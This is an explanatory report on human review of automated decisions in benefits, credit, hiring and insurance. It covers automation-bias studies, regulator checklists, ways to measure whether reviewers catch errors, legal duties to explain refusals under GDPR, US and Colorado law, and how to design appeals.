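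The researchers used signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell true cases from false ones (sensitivity, d′) from the amount of evidence the person requires before saying yes (the criterion, c):

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of true themes the person accepts, F is the share of false themes they accept, and Z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A lower c means the person accepts themes on weaker evidence.

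Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations required less evidence. Their criterion was 0.19 lower with a recommendation alone than with no help, and 0.34 lower when the recommendation came with an explanation. For example, a reviewer with a sensitivity of 1 whose criterion fell from 1.16, the study's baseline, to 0.82 would accept 37% of true cases instead of 25%, but also 9% of false ones instead of 5%. In a fraud review, nearly twice as many innocent people would face an accusation.

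Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling true themes from false ones, but their standard of evidence (the criterion) shifted just as much as other participants'. They were members of the public, so the result suggests, but does not show, that professionals would shift too. The evidence for removing the recommendation is also weaker than it first appears. The group that explored the evidence without a recommendation had a criterion 0.09 lower than people with no help. This difference was not statistically significant, but its margin of error includes a fall of 0.19, the same as for a recommendation alone.

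### Professionals who ignored good advice and absorbed bad advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested people who make such decisions for a living in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game in which they chose how much borrowed money to return. The researchers then trained software to predict who would perform well. A "fair" version ignored gender and nationality, while a "generic" version used both and favoured men and Germans.

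Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, with advice from one version of the software or with none. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed. Most would have earned more by always following the advice of either version. Even when the advice clearly favored one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time. Participants with advice earned no more than those without it.

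The advice still influenced participants. Without software, they tended to favour women. With the fair version, that preference disappeared. With the generic version, they favoured men, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They followed the fair version no more often than the generic one.

The researchers conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to follow software, rather than automation bias. This finding describes how often they took the advice, but a discriminatory system can change who gets a loan even when reviewers reject many of its recommendations. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants, professionals put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the software and said they rarely learned how their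 decisions turned out.

Participants in this experiment saw the applicants only as profiles on a screen and could not phone them or ask for a payslip. The results are therefore better evidence of how people weigh advice than of how well they find errors in a file.

Other research on experts is inconsistent. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) reviewed 37 studies of people using AI to analyse data. Even when the software always suggested one answer for the user to accept or reject, researchers disagreed about whether experts in the field trusted it too much. Ziadeh and Knoche attribute this to vague descriptions of tasks and too little testing with the intended users. They also note that experts can often decide from the raw data and depend less on explanations of individual recommendations. This suggests that professionals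 may resist bad advice better in their own field, but experience doesn't guarantee it. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, and wrong AI suggestions made even the experienced ones much less accurate.

A deployer therefore cannot assume that its reviewers trust the software too much or too little. It has to measure what they do.

### What a working review needs

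The EDPS published its checklist on human intervention in May 2026 for the EU's own institutions, but any deployer can use it. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens issued its final guidance in July 2025, according to its press release *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). The checklist and the guidance both organise good practice well, but some of their recommendations have stronger evidence than others.

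The EDPS recommends that job descriptions explicitly allow reviewers to override the system. Reviewers should also be able to halt the whole system if they suspect a general fault, without risking reprisals. A reviewer who sees the same wrong record in ten files can then stop the system before the error is repeated. The Polish job centres are good evidence that formal permission is not enough, though they don't prove that stronger protection would have produced better decisions.

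The checklist also calls for a record of every override. This record helps find faults in the software, but a deployer that examines only overrides recreates the incentive that discouraged the Polish advisers from overriding the software. It should also examine a sample of approvals and ask for the same short explanation for both.

A deployer can set the EDPS's limit on cases per shift by timing reviewers as they carefully decide a sample of cases without the software. If a case typically takes them 25 minutes and they have six hours a day for reviews, the limit is 14. The evidence that haste increases automation bias supports having a limit, but it comes mainly from aviation and can't be used to set the number for a benefits agency. The EDPS also advises against giving reviewers other tasks at the same time, and recommends breaks after the most serious or distressing decisions.

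Reviewers need the original records, and a way to correct them or contact the person affected. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of an algorithm that treats an unusually large amount as a sign of fraud when someone has misplaced a comma. A reviewer may spot this at once, but only if they can see the document.

Explaining the software's reasoning to reviewers is a poor substitute for making them able to change the outcome. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, described by the EDPS, participants chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with an easily understood explanation. Other research has found that explanations reduce overreliance when the task is hard and people have a reason to think carefully. A deployer should test explanations on cases where the recommendation is wrong, because persuasive explanations do the most damage in those cases.

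The reviewer can read the file and record a decision before seeing the recommendation. Both authorities suggest this, and the EDPS points to radiology, where some clinicians already work this way. The word-puzzle experiment did not test this sequence, but it supports the reasoning because recommendations lowered people's standard of evidence. The method is slow because the reviewer has to assess each case in full. A deployer can use it for every accusation of fraud and for a random sample of routine cases.

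The EDPS distinguishes between having a second reviewer check the first one's decision and having two people decide at the same time without seeing each other's answers. The second arrangement better prevents one person's mistake from influencing the other, though the support for it comes more from logic than from experiments. If both reviewers use the same faulty record, it would still mislead them both, so at least one should look for evidence from another source.

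The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests mixing flagged cases with randomly chosen ones that the software did not flag, so that reviewers cannot assume every file contains a problem. The EDPS recommends rotating staff between tasks and regularly having them decide without the software. Training should include real system failures, since research has found that direct experience of a system's errors reduces automation bias. Reviewers also need to learn which of their decisions were wrong. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study said this feedback was missing from their work.

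### Detecting a rubber stamp

Many deployers track the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change or reject. According to the EDPS, an outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The override rate alone cannot show whether the officers had stopped checking or the system was usually right, so someone has to investigate how many recommendations were wrong.

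Suppose an audit of 1,000 recommendations finds that 60 were wrong, and reviewers overturned only 5. Their catch rate is at most 5 ÷ 60, or about 8%, and it is lower if any of the 5 overturned recommendations were correct. The table compares three hypothetical teams that each reviewed 1,000 recommendations.

| | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 60 | 6 | 60 |
| Recommendations overturned | 5 | 5 | 60 |
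| Wrong ones among those overturned | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Override rate | 0.5% | 0.5% | 6% |
| Catch rate | 7% | 83% | 17% |
| Wrong outcomes after review | 57 | 1 | 100 |

Teams A and B have the same override rate, but A misses nearly all of the software's errors, while B misses almost none. Team C overturns exactly as many recommendations as the software gets wrong, but most of the ones it overturns were correct, so its reviews increase the number of wrong outcomes from 60 to 100. Managers should therefore never set a target for overrides, because staff could meet it by overturning cases at random.

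Because investigating all 1,000 cases is expensive, the deployer could investigate only the 5 cases Team A overturned and a random 300 of the 995 it approved. If 17 of the 300 were wrong, then about 56 of the 995 probably were, which gives a catch rate of 7%. Allowing for chance, the true rate is likely to be between about 4% and 10%, so the deployer can safely conclude that the review is failing.

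The EDPS gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate for decision logs. For a team that reviews 1,000 cases, a 10% sample would contain 100 files and perhaps six errors, too few to measure a catch rate. The number of errors in the sample matters more than the percentage of files. Auditing happens after the decisions are made, so it cannot protect the people in the sample. The EDPS also warns that it may miss errors concentrated in a small group unless the sample covers that group properly.

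#### Planted errors

A quicker method is to insert test cases with known errors into the reviewers' work. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens compares this to mystery shopping. If reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, their observed catch rate is 40%, and their true rate on such errors is probably between 28% and 54%. The test cases must use invented people, or the deployer must intercept them before they affect a real person.

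The closest precedent is airport security, where software inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable times and immediately tells screeners whether they missed one. The EDPS credits this with keeping screeners alert. Screeners can see the weapon in the image, but a benefit decision may be wrong because nobody requested a payslip. Some planted errors should therefore be ones that reviewers can find only by looking outside the file. If every planted error is an obvious typing mistake, the catch rate will make reviewers seem much better at finding errors than they are.

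#### Time stamps and changes of mind

The system's logs can reveal rubber-stamping before an audit does. Warning signs include approvals made in less time than it takes to open the file, dozens of decisions submitted together, identical explanations, and reviewers who never disagree with the system. Cigna's average review time of 1.2 seconds would have failed a check on speed. A longer time is weak evidence of careful review, however, because a reviewer can leave a file open and do something else.

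When reviewers record a judgement before seeing the software's answer, the deployer can also check how often they switch to that answer and whether they were right to switch. Suppose reviewers initially disagree with the software in 40 of 200 cases, then switch to its answer in 30 of them. If an investigation finds that their first answer was right in 18 of those 30, switching corrected 12 mistakes and introduced 18.

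All these measures depend on someone being able to establish the right answer. That is often possible for a debt or an eligibility rule, but it is harder to establish whether a hiring decision was fair. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) concludes that, for now, expert testimony appears to be the only workable way to prove automation bias. When the right answer is hard to establish, a deployer can have a panel decide a sample of cases without seeing the software's output, and compare its decisions with the reviewers'. A large gap would need an explanation, though agreement would not prove that either group was right.

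The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to challenge an algorithm. Deployers can reduce that risk by telling staff in advance that tests will take place, and by responding to poor results by changing workloads and training before blaming individuals.

### The case against human approval

Some critics think that improving reviews cannot make human oversight work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask. In his view, requiring oversight anyway gives the public false reassurance, makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed software, and lets agencies and vendors blame the employee who signed. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight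 works, before the public or its representatives approve the system.

Experimental evidence supports this pessimism. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone. The Joint Research Centre's professionals fit that pattern, since most would have earned more by letting the software choose.

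In lending, replacing human judgement with software can also benefit the lender. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, in *Rise of the Machines*, studied an American car-loan company that randomly assigned applications to software or to human underwriters. The software's loans earned about 10% more profit and had a default rate about 7% lower. Those results cover only the loans the company made, so they do not show how many reliable borrowers either method refused, which is the error that matters most to an applicant.

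Human review can also make decisions less accurate, which supports its critics. If 6% of recommendations are wrong, and a reviewer catches 30% of those but overturns 5% of the correct ones, the error rate rises from 6% to 8.9%. Review may still be worthwhile if the errors it prevents are much more harmful than those it adds. The threshold formula compares these harms.

### When review helps

The objection is strongest against a reviewer who looks at the same data as the software and has nothing to add. In the pooled experiments, human-AI combinations tended to do better where people alone outperformed the AI, and worse where the AI outperformed people. A deployer can therefore send reviewers the cases where they have an advantage, usually because they can get information the software lacks. HMRC's staff had that advantage in the 2024 pilot, when they searched payroll records before contacting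 anyone.

Credit decisions may offer similar opportunities. In *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), the German research institute HIIG describes how front-desk staff, risk analysts and outside agencies work alongside automated models. It argues that human judgement is indispensable because real lives are often too complex for the models alone. The car-loan trial is a reason to test that claim before relying on it. A lender could randomly assign unusual applications to software alone or to software with a reviewer, and compare repayments. To learn about wrongful refusals, it would also have to make some of the loans that each method refused.

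Reviewers also need to be free to act against their employer's immediate interest. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of a firm that assesses insurance claims and tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. Giving those reviewers more time and better screens would not fix this problem. An insurer can reduce it by not basing reviewers' pay or appraisals on how much they deny, and by having someone outside the claims department audit the results.

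Green's point about blame concerns who answers for a failure, which a deployer can decide before launch. The EDPS recommends investigating the underlying cause of each failure instead of looking for a scapegoat, and reassessing the review whenever the software changes. If a reviewer with 200 files a day misses an error, the investigation should start with the manager who set the workload. The executive who approved the system should remain responsible for its results, including errors that a reviewer signed off on.

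A deployer can meet Green's demand for evidence before launch by giving reviewers a few hundred past cases with known answers and comparing the software alone, the reviewers alone, and the two together. If the combination does worse than the software alone, the deployer should change the review or, where the law allows, drop it. If it drops the review, it should treat the decisions as solely automated and give the people affected the legal safeguards for such decisions. If the reviewers do better without the software, the deployer should leave the decision to them.

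## Telling people what was decided and why

Even good reviewers miss some wrong recommendations, and the affected person may be the only one who knows that a record is wrong. To spot the mistake, that person needs to know that software played a part, why it produced this result, and what would have changed the result.

Deployers can easily provide one of these and assume they have provided all three. A line in the terms and conditions about "automated systems" gives notice, but it doesn't explain any particular refusal. "Your income was too low" is a reason, but the applicant still doesn't know whether a pay rise of £100 a month would be enough.

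The law is strongest on notice and weakest on what would change the outcome.

| | Notice that a system is used | Reasons for this outcome | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, for solely automated decisions | When the organisation collects the data | On request | No separate duty, but one accepted way to give reasons |
| US federal credit law | No general duty | Specific reasons for a refusal | No duty |
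| Colorado, from 1 January 2027 | Before use; a public notice is enough | Within 30 days, the decision and the system's role; draft rules add the main reasons | Under the draft rules, only when information was missing |

Under the GDPR, people have to ask for the reasons behind their own result, using the right of access in Article 15, so a refused applicant who doesn't know about that right may never learn why they were refused. The duty to explain the logic is certain to apply only when the decision was solely automated. If a human reviewer was meaningfully involved, the applicant can still get a copy of their data, but perhaps not an explanation of how the software used it.

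### The €10 phone contract

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in the leading case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. When CK asked for an explanation, the agency gave her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". But the score indicated very good credit, so it could not explain the refusal.

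In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the agency had not explained enough. The agency gave CK nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already complied. CK went back to court. The judges appointed an expert, who proposed giving CK her data, the formula, the value the agency gave her on each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert also proposed giving her a list of scores the agency had produced by the same method in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

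The EU court chose a different standard, which requires the agency to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, briefly and in terms she can understand. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it could be sufficient to tell people how far different data would have changed their result. The agency also has to explain why the score it gave CK differed from the one that led to the refusal.

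The agency had argued that its method was a trade secret. The court held that a company cannot refuse an explanation outright on that ground. The company must show the protected material to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria's rule that trade secrets normally override the right of access was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. The ruling left CK's own dispute for the Austrian court to decide (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

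A short explanation is easier to understand than the expert's list, but harder to check. "Equal weighting" was easy to understand, but it didn't match what had happened. Someone who suspects an explanation is false now depends on a regulator or judge to examine the real calculation, and CK had already waited more than five years since winning in 2019. A deployer can avoid such disputes by saving the data, software version and result for every decision, so that staff explain the calculation that was actually used.

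Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply an explanation that met the new standard. In the September 2025 case about automated credit-scoring indicators, Austria's data protection authority ordered disclosures from both the credit agency and the energy supplier that had used its assessment, according to PPC Land. Deployers that buy scores should therefore expect to be held accountable for them.

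### Hamburg's fine for unexplained refusals

A finance company in Hamburg used software to decide online credit card applications, with no human involved. The company refused several people who had good credit. When they asked why, its replies were too general for them to understand the decision. Some complained to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, the HmbBfDI.

The commissioner fined the company €492,000 and announced the fine on 30 September 2025 in the HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025). According to the fullest account, the HmbBfDI's annual report *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, the company failed to explain its system's criteria when it collected applicants' data, and failed to tell applicants who asked about a refusal which factors were decisive in their case. Without that information, applicants could not effectively ask for human review, give their side or contest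 the result.

During the investigation, the company worked with the regulator on new wording for its refusals, meant to help applicants understand the decision while protecting the company's legitimate secrets. The regulator reduced the fine considerably because of this cooperation, and the company accepted the fine. The regulator has not named the company or published the new wording, so other lenders can't copy it.

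The regulator fined the company for failing to explain its refusals, and did not have to show that any of them was wrong. But an unexplained refusal of an applicant with a good credit record is a reason to check the software. If the company had checked, it might have found a fault, or a sound reason it could have given at the start.

Two years before the Hamburg fine, Berlin's regulator fined a bank for the same failure with the same product. Deutsche Kreditbank was fined €300,000 in May 2023 after its software refused a credit card to a customer with a good credit history and a high income, according to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker. The Berlin commissioner, Meike Kamp, said that companies must justify automated decisions "in a valid and comprehensible manner", as quoted in IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making*.

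### Reasons for credit refusals in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act already entitles rejected credit applicants to the specific reasons for the decision, in what lenders call an adverse-action notice. This duty applies whether a person or software made the decision, so a lender cannot avoid it by adding a human reviewer. The Fair Credit Reporting Act imposes further duties when the lender used a credit report.

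The details are in Regulation B and regulators' guidance, both of which can change without a vote in Congress. A lender should check the current versions before it settles the wording of its notices.

### Colorado's 30 days

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) extends the duty to explain beyond credit to jobs, housing, insurance, health care, education and public benefits. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, a deployer must describe in plain language what it decided and what role the system played. It must also tell people how to find out the system's name, version, developer and data sources, and how to use their rights to correct that data and ask for human review.

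The act requires an account of the system's role but doesn't explicitly require the reasons for the outcome. The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (11 August 2026) would require them. A deployer could not simply refer to its "internal standards or policies", and would have to disclose a score if it was one of the main reasons. In one example, a landlord tells a tenant that a risk score of 82 out of 100 led to a deposit of two months' rent instead of one.

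A deployer that could not explain how the system influenced a decision would be breaking the law, so buyers need to get that information from the vendor before they sign a contract. The act requires developers to supply what deployers reasonably need for their notices.

Some of the draft's model answers are still weak. The draft accepts "credit score and length of employment" as a specific reason, although an applicant could not tell from those words whether the lender had the wrong start date for their job. In a much better example, a home buyer is told that a grant was refused because their income is above the programme's $75,000 limit, which the buyer can check against a payslip.

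The state published a revised draft on 6 October. The US Chamber of Commerce argues that parts of the draft go beyond the act and that the final rules will come too close to the start date (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). It wants at least 12 months to comply. The attorney general has offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. As of 20 November, the start date was still 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

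The complaint is fair about the wording of letters, because nobody can finish a template before the rules are final. But a company that doesn't know why its software refuses people needs to fix that whatever the rules say.

Colorado's law is weaker than the GDPR on trade secrets. A deployer may withhold them if it tells the consumer it has done so, and it doesn't have to show them to a regulator or court first. The act also excludes activities related to fraud-prevention technology, so a customer whose bank freezes their account on suspicion of fraud may get no explanation under it. Banks have good reason to keep detection methods from thieves, but they can usually say which payment they are asking about without revealing what made it look suspicious.

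Only the attorney general can enforce the act. The National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) reports a maximum fine of $20,000 per violation, usually after the company has had 60 days to correct the problem. California's rules take effect on the same day. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, explains that they let Californians ask about a business's use of the technology, or opt out of it, without waiting for a bad result.

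### Calculating what would change the result

Computed recourse is a method for finding the smallest feasible change to a person's data that would reverse the outcome. The deployer first decides which facts a person can change, and in which direction. It then gives each change a cost, such as the effort or time it would take, and searches for the cheapest combination that reaches the cut-off. In symbols, where x is the person's current data and x′ the changed data:

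minimise cost(x, x′), subject to score(x′) ≥ cut-off and x′ being feasible for that person

Suppose a lender accepts applicants who score at least 60 on this formula:

score = 40 + 0.01 × monthly income − 8 × missed payments

An applicant who earns £2,400 a month and has missed one payment scores 40 + 24 − 8 = 56.

| Change | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Earn £200 more a month | 58 | Refused |
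| Earn £400 more a month | 60 | Accepted |
| Wait until the missed payment lapses | 64 | Accepted |
| Wait until it lapses, while income falls to £2,000 | 60 | Accepted |

The smallest change depends on the applicant. Waiting is easier if the missed payment lapses in three months, but if it lapses in three years, a second job may be quicker. The lender doesn't know which the applicant would prefer, so it should explain both options.

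The applicant could not learn any of this from the score alone. Someone who earns £1,600 and has never missed a payment also scores 56, but waiting would not help that person, who would need to earn 25% more.

### How the advice fails

The simplest failure is advice that the person can't follow. Nobody can undo a missed payment, and someone living on a fixed pension of £1,600 may have no way to earn another £400. Even when a reason is accurate and can change, the change may not be enough to reverse the decision. An applicant with an income of £1,000 and three missed payments scores 26, and would score only 50 once all three had lapsed.

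To measure this, the lender can sample refused applicants, list the changes each could realistically make within a year, and count how many could not reach 60. It should tell those people that they are unlikely to qualify within the year, so they don't waste time and money on another application.

Changing one fact may change another. Suppose the formula also deducted 5 points from anyone who had been in their job for less than six months. If the first applicant moved to a new employer to earn the extra £400, their score would fall from 56 to 55. The advice has to cover everything that would change along with the income.

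Advice can also go out of date. If the lender raises the cut-off to 62 while the applicant is looking for better-paid work, an income of £2,800 will no longer be enough. To measure how often this happens, the lender can keep a copy of all the advice it gives. Before each update, it can make the advised changes to the old applications and run them through the new version. If 150 out of 1,000 would now fail, the update would make 15% of the advice out of date.

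The lender could build in a margin by advising an income of £3,000 instead of £2,800. That advice would still hold under the new cut-off, but it would discourage people who could have qualified with less. A better remedy is to honour the advice for a fixed period, as a shop honours a written quote. The lender would then make some loans that are too risky under its new model, but it can limit the cost by keeping the period short and excluding anyone who misses another payment.

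The most serious failure is giving a reason that did not affect the score, as apparently happened with CK's "equal weighting". This can happen when a letter uses reasons written for an older version of the software, or when a second, simpler model generates the explanations. To test for it, staff can improve the stated factor in a sample of refused applications and run them through the live system again. If the score doesn't improve in 27 of 300 cases, the stated reason was wrong in 9% of the sample, and the rate among all refused applications is probably between 6% and 13%.

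Even an honest lender can have trouble naming the main reason, because it depends on whom the applicant is compared with. Compared with a typical successful applicant who earns £3,000 and has no missed payments, the first applicant loses 6 points for income and 8 for the missed payment. If the typical successful applicant earns £3,600 instead, the first applicant loses 12 points for income, so income becomes the main reason. The lender should choose one comparison in advance and use it for everyone. When two reasons are this close, it should give both.

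All three failure rates depend on the lender's model, its customers and how often it updates the software. One lender's results are a poor guide to another's, so each lender needs to run these tests on its own refusals.

### Two letters about the same refusal

A lender could send the first applicant this letter:

> Thank you for your application. After careful consideration, we are unable to offer you a loan because you did not meet our internal lending criteria. We may use automated systems and information from third parties. You are welcome to apply again in future.

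Or it could send this one:

> We have refused your loan application. We used software to make this decision, and no member of staff reviewed it. The reasons were your income of £2,400 a month, which you gave on your application form, and a payment you missed in May 2026, which your credit card company reported. If your payment record stays the same, you will qualify with an income of £2,800 a month. If your income stays the same, you will qualify from 1 June 2027, when we stop counting the missed payment. We will honour this until 31 July 2027 unless you miss another payment. If either fact is wrong, or you would like a person to review your application, you can call us or use the link below.

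If a rejection letter doesn't give the specific reason, the applicant has nothing to check. When the decision relied on a missed payment that belongs to someone with a similar name, the applicant won't find out, and may apply again and get the same answer. The letter should state the missed payment, its date and the source of the record, so the applicant knows what to dispute and whom to contact.

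Telling applicants what would have been enough also keeps most of the lender's method private, because they don't learn how many points each fact is worth. A competitor who collected enough of these letters could work out a formula as simple as this one, but would find it much harder with a model that uses hundreds of facts. Dishonest applicants are a more immediate problem, because they learn what income to claim. The lender can catch this by checking payslips.

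Before using a letter like this, the lender should show it to a few dozen customers and ask what they would do next. HMRC's staff made similar calls when they restarted the Child Benefit checks. If many customers can't say which fact to check or how to challenge it, the lender needs to rewrite the letter, even if its lawyers have approved it.

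## Appeals, correction and putting things back

A good refusal letter tells the affected person which fact to dispute. If they appeal, the review may be the first time anyone compares the software's data with what really happened.

Poor design can make an appeal fail before anyone considers its merits. Payments may stop during the appeal, the evidence may no longer exist, or the person hearing the case may have no power to change the result.

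### Whether to pause the decision

Pausing a decision until the appeal is over protects people affected by the software's mistakes. Without a pause, someone who wins after a month without income gets the money back but may already have missed the rent. But pausing also means the deployer keeps paying some people who are not entitled to the money, and some people may appeal just to gain time.

The balance depends on three quantities. Let q be the share of appeals that succeed, H the harm to a successful appellant of going without the money in the meantime, and U the amount the deployer can't recover from an unsuccessful one. Pausing does more good than harm when:

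q > U ÷ (U + H)

Suppose an appeal takes four weeks, the benefit is £100 a week, and the agency recovers half of any overpayment, so U is £200. If going without the benefit costs an eligible claimant £500 in late fees and hardship, the agency should pause when more than about 29% of appeals succeed. If 50 out of 100 succeed, it should pause. But if the pause attracts another 100 people who appeal only to gain time, the success rate falls to 25%, and pausing does more harm than good. The agency could discourage them by deciding appeals within a week, which would reduce what they gain by stalling from £200 to £50.

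Deployers worry that delay helps fraudsters. This worry is justified when lifting a freeze could let money disappear, but much less so for an old debt.

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* lets law enforcement bodies skip the usual safeguards for automated decisions if, for example, these would hamper the detection of crime. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. A bank could adopt a similar rule for account freezes, with a person checking each one within hours, and could let customers receive wages and pay rent in the meantime. A benefits agency can usually ask the claimant before acting, as HMRC now does before suspending Child Benefit.

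### Who has to prove what, and by when

Affected people often hold the best records, which is one reason to put the burden of proof on them. A parent, for example, can quickly get a letter from a child's school. But the deployer made the claim and has the data behind it, while the affected person may have to prove a negative, such as never having boarded a flight.

A fair way to divide the burden of proof is to have the deployer first produce the original records and show that they justify the decision. The affected person then supplies the facts that only they know. If the deployer can't produce the records, the appeal succeeds.

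Independent bodies that settle disputes between social media users and platforms in the EU use a similar rule. Appeals Centre Europe may decide for the user by default if the platform does not supply the disputed content within 30 days, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). This gives platforms a reason to keep and share their records, but a default decision does not establish whether the platform was right.

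A short appeal deadline lets the deployer close cases while the evidence is fresh, but a longer one helps people who are ill, abroad or waiting for documents. Under MiDAS, Michigan's ten-day limit could run out before people saw the questionnaire. A deployer can avoid this by counting from the day the person receives the decision and accepting late appeals when there is a good reason.

The deployer needs a deadline too, or it could defeat an appeal by never answering it. Two days might be right for a frozen account and a month for a refused credit card. If the deployer misses its deadline, it should suspend the decision until it answers, unless doing so would let someone move money that couldn't be recovered.

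### Who hears the appeal, and what they can do

The original reviewer knows the file and can correct an obvious slip in minutes, but may be reluctant to admit a mistake. A colleague can look at the case afresh, but works for the same employer. An outside reviewer is more independent, but slower and dependent on the deployer for records.

In US Medicare Advantage plans, if the insurer rejects a patient's appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) compares Medicare Advantage with two other types of plan that have no automatic outside review. In 2025, large insurers reversed 67% of the denials that patients or their doctors appealed in Medicare Advantage. The figure was 47% in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43% in the Affordable Care Act's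 insurance marketplaces.

The US health department's inspector general has suggested that insurers may check their denials more carefully when they know an outsider will review them. That is plausible, but the plans being compared also cover different patients and treatments, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from outside review.

The person hearing an appeal should accept new evidence, because someone who didn't know what data the software used had no chance to answer it. This holds even though limiting appeals to the original file encourages people to send all their evidence at the start. The person hearing the appeal should also be able to reverse the decision. If they can only recommend a change, the appellant may persuade them and still not get the money.

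### Correcting every copy

Suppose a bank wrongly reports a customer to a shared fraud database. By the time the customer wins an appeal, 12 other banks have read the entry and three have refused to open an account. Deleting the entry keeps it out of future searches but doesn't reverse the three refusals or remove any copies the banks made.

The bank should therefore contact everyone who received the entry, ask them to correct their copies, and ask the three banks to reconsider. This takes time, and a message might draw attention to the entry at a bank that had ignored it. If that is a real risk, the bank can ask the customer whom to contact. The GDPR generally requires an organisation to tell each recipient about a correction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The bank can reliably reach every recipient only if it recorded who received the data.

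The error can also return if an outside supplier still has the wrong record, because the supplier's next monthly update may put that record back into the bank's system. Staff should correct the record at its source and check again after the update.

Putting things back also means undoing the consequences of the decision. If a frozen account caused the customer to miss a loan payment, the bank should refund any late fee and have the missed payment removed from the customer's credit record. It should then look for other customers with the same problem, which the Australian government failed to do when it lost Robodebt appeals.

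### Three rights to contest a decision

European, British and Colorado law all give people a way to challenge automated decisions, but on different terms.

| | GDPR Article 22(3) | UK Article 22C | Colorado SB 26-189, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Significant, solely automated, and based on contract or consent | Significant and solely automated | Adverse outcomes that software materially influenced, even if a person decided |
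| What people can ask for | Human intervention, a chance to give their side, and a way to contest the result | The same, plus information about the decision | Correction of wrong data, and human review "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Who can enforce it | Regulators, or the person in court | Regulator, or the person in court | Attorney general only |

None of these provisions explicitly requires the deployer to pause the decision during a challenge, or settles who must prove what. Under the GDPR, an organisation normally has a month to respond, or up to three if the request is complex. With some exceptions, people can also demand that the organisation restrict its use of disputed data while it checks whether the data are accurate. The British government can set detailed rules on how and when deployers must provide the safeguards.

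The European and British rights can both fail when a deployer wrongly believes that a human made the decision. Inside Privacy (2026) reports that many of the UK employers in the ICO's recruitment review appear to have made this mistake by treating their tools as decision support. Such an employer may never tell applicants that they can contest the result.

Colorado's law avoids that problem because it applies even when a person made the final decision. It also requires reviewers to be trained, to consider the available primary evidence, to have the authority to change the decision, and not to default to the software's output. But the law doesn't define "commercially reasonable", so a lender could argue that reviewing the refusal of a $200 loan costs too much.

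The proposed rules would narrow that loophole. They list factors for judging what is commercially reasonable and presume in some cases that a review should take place, according to the law firm Seyfarth. Where feasible, the reviewer must also be independent of the person who made the original decision and able to review it without the software's help. The US Chamber of Commerce wants more time to comply, but it too counts human review among the most important obligations. If the state phases in the duties, the Chamber wants the highest-impact ones to come first, Crenshaw writes.

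Colorado's law has other gaps. It requires a deployer to correct false data but not a score or prediction, so a lender could delete someone else's missed payment from an applicant's file and leave the applicant's score unchanged. The law excludes content moderation as well as fraud prevention. It also largely exempts health care organisations, and insurers covered by the state's separate insurance rules. The Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1139* (2026) covers part of that gap by barring insurers from denying care as medically unnecessary based solely on an AI system's output, without review by a clinician or other competent professional.

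### Few people appeal

Medicare Advantage insurers usually require patients to get approval before expensive treatment. In 2024 they denied 4.1 million requests in whole or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, up from 7.5% in 2019. The insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials.

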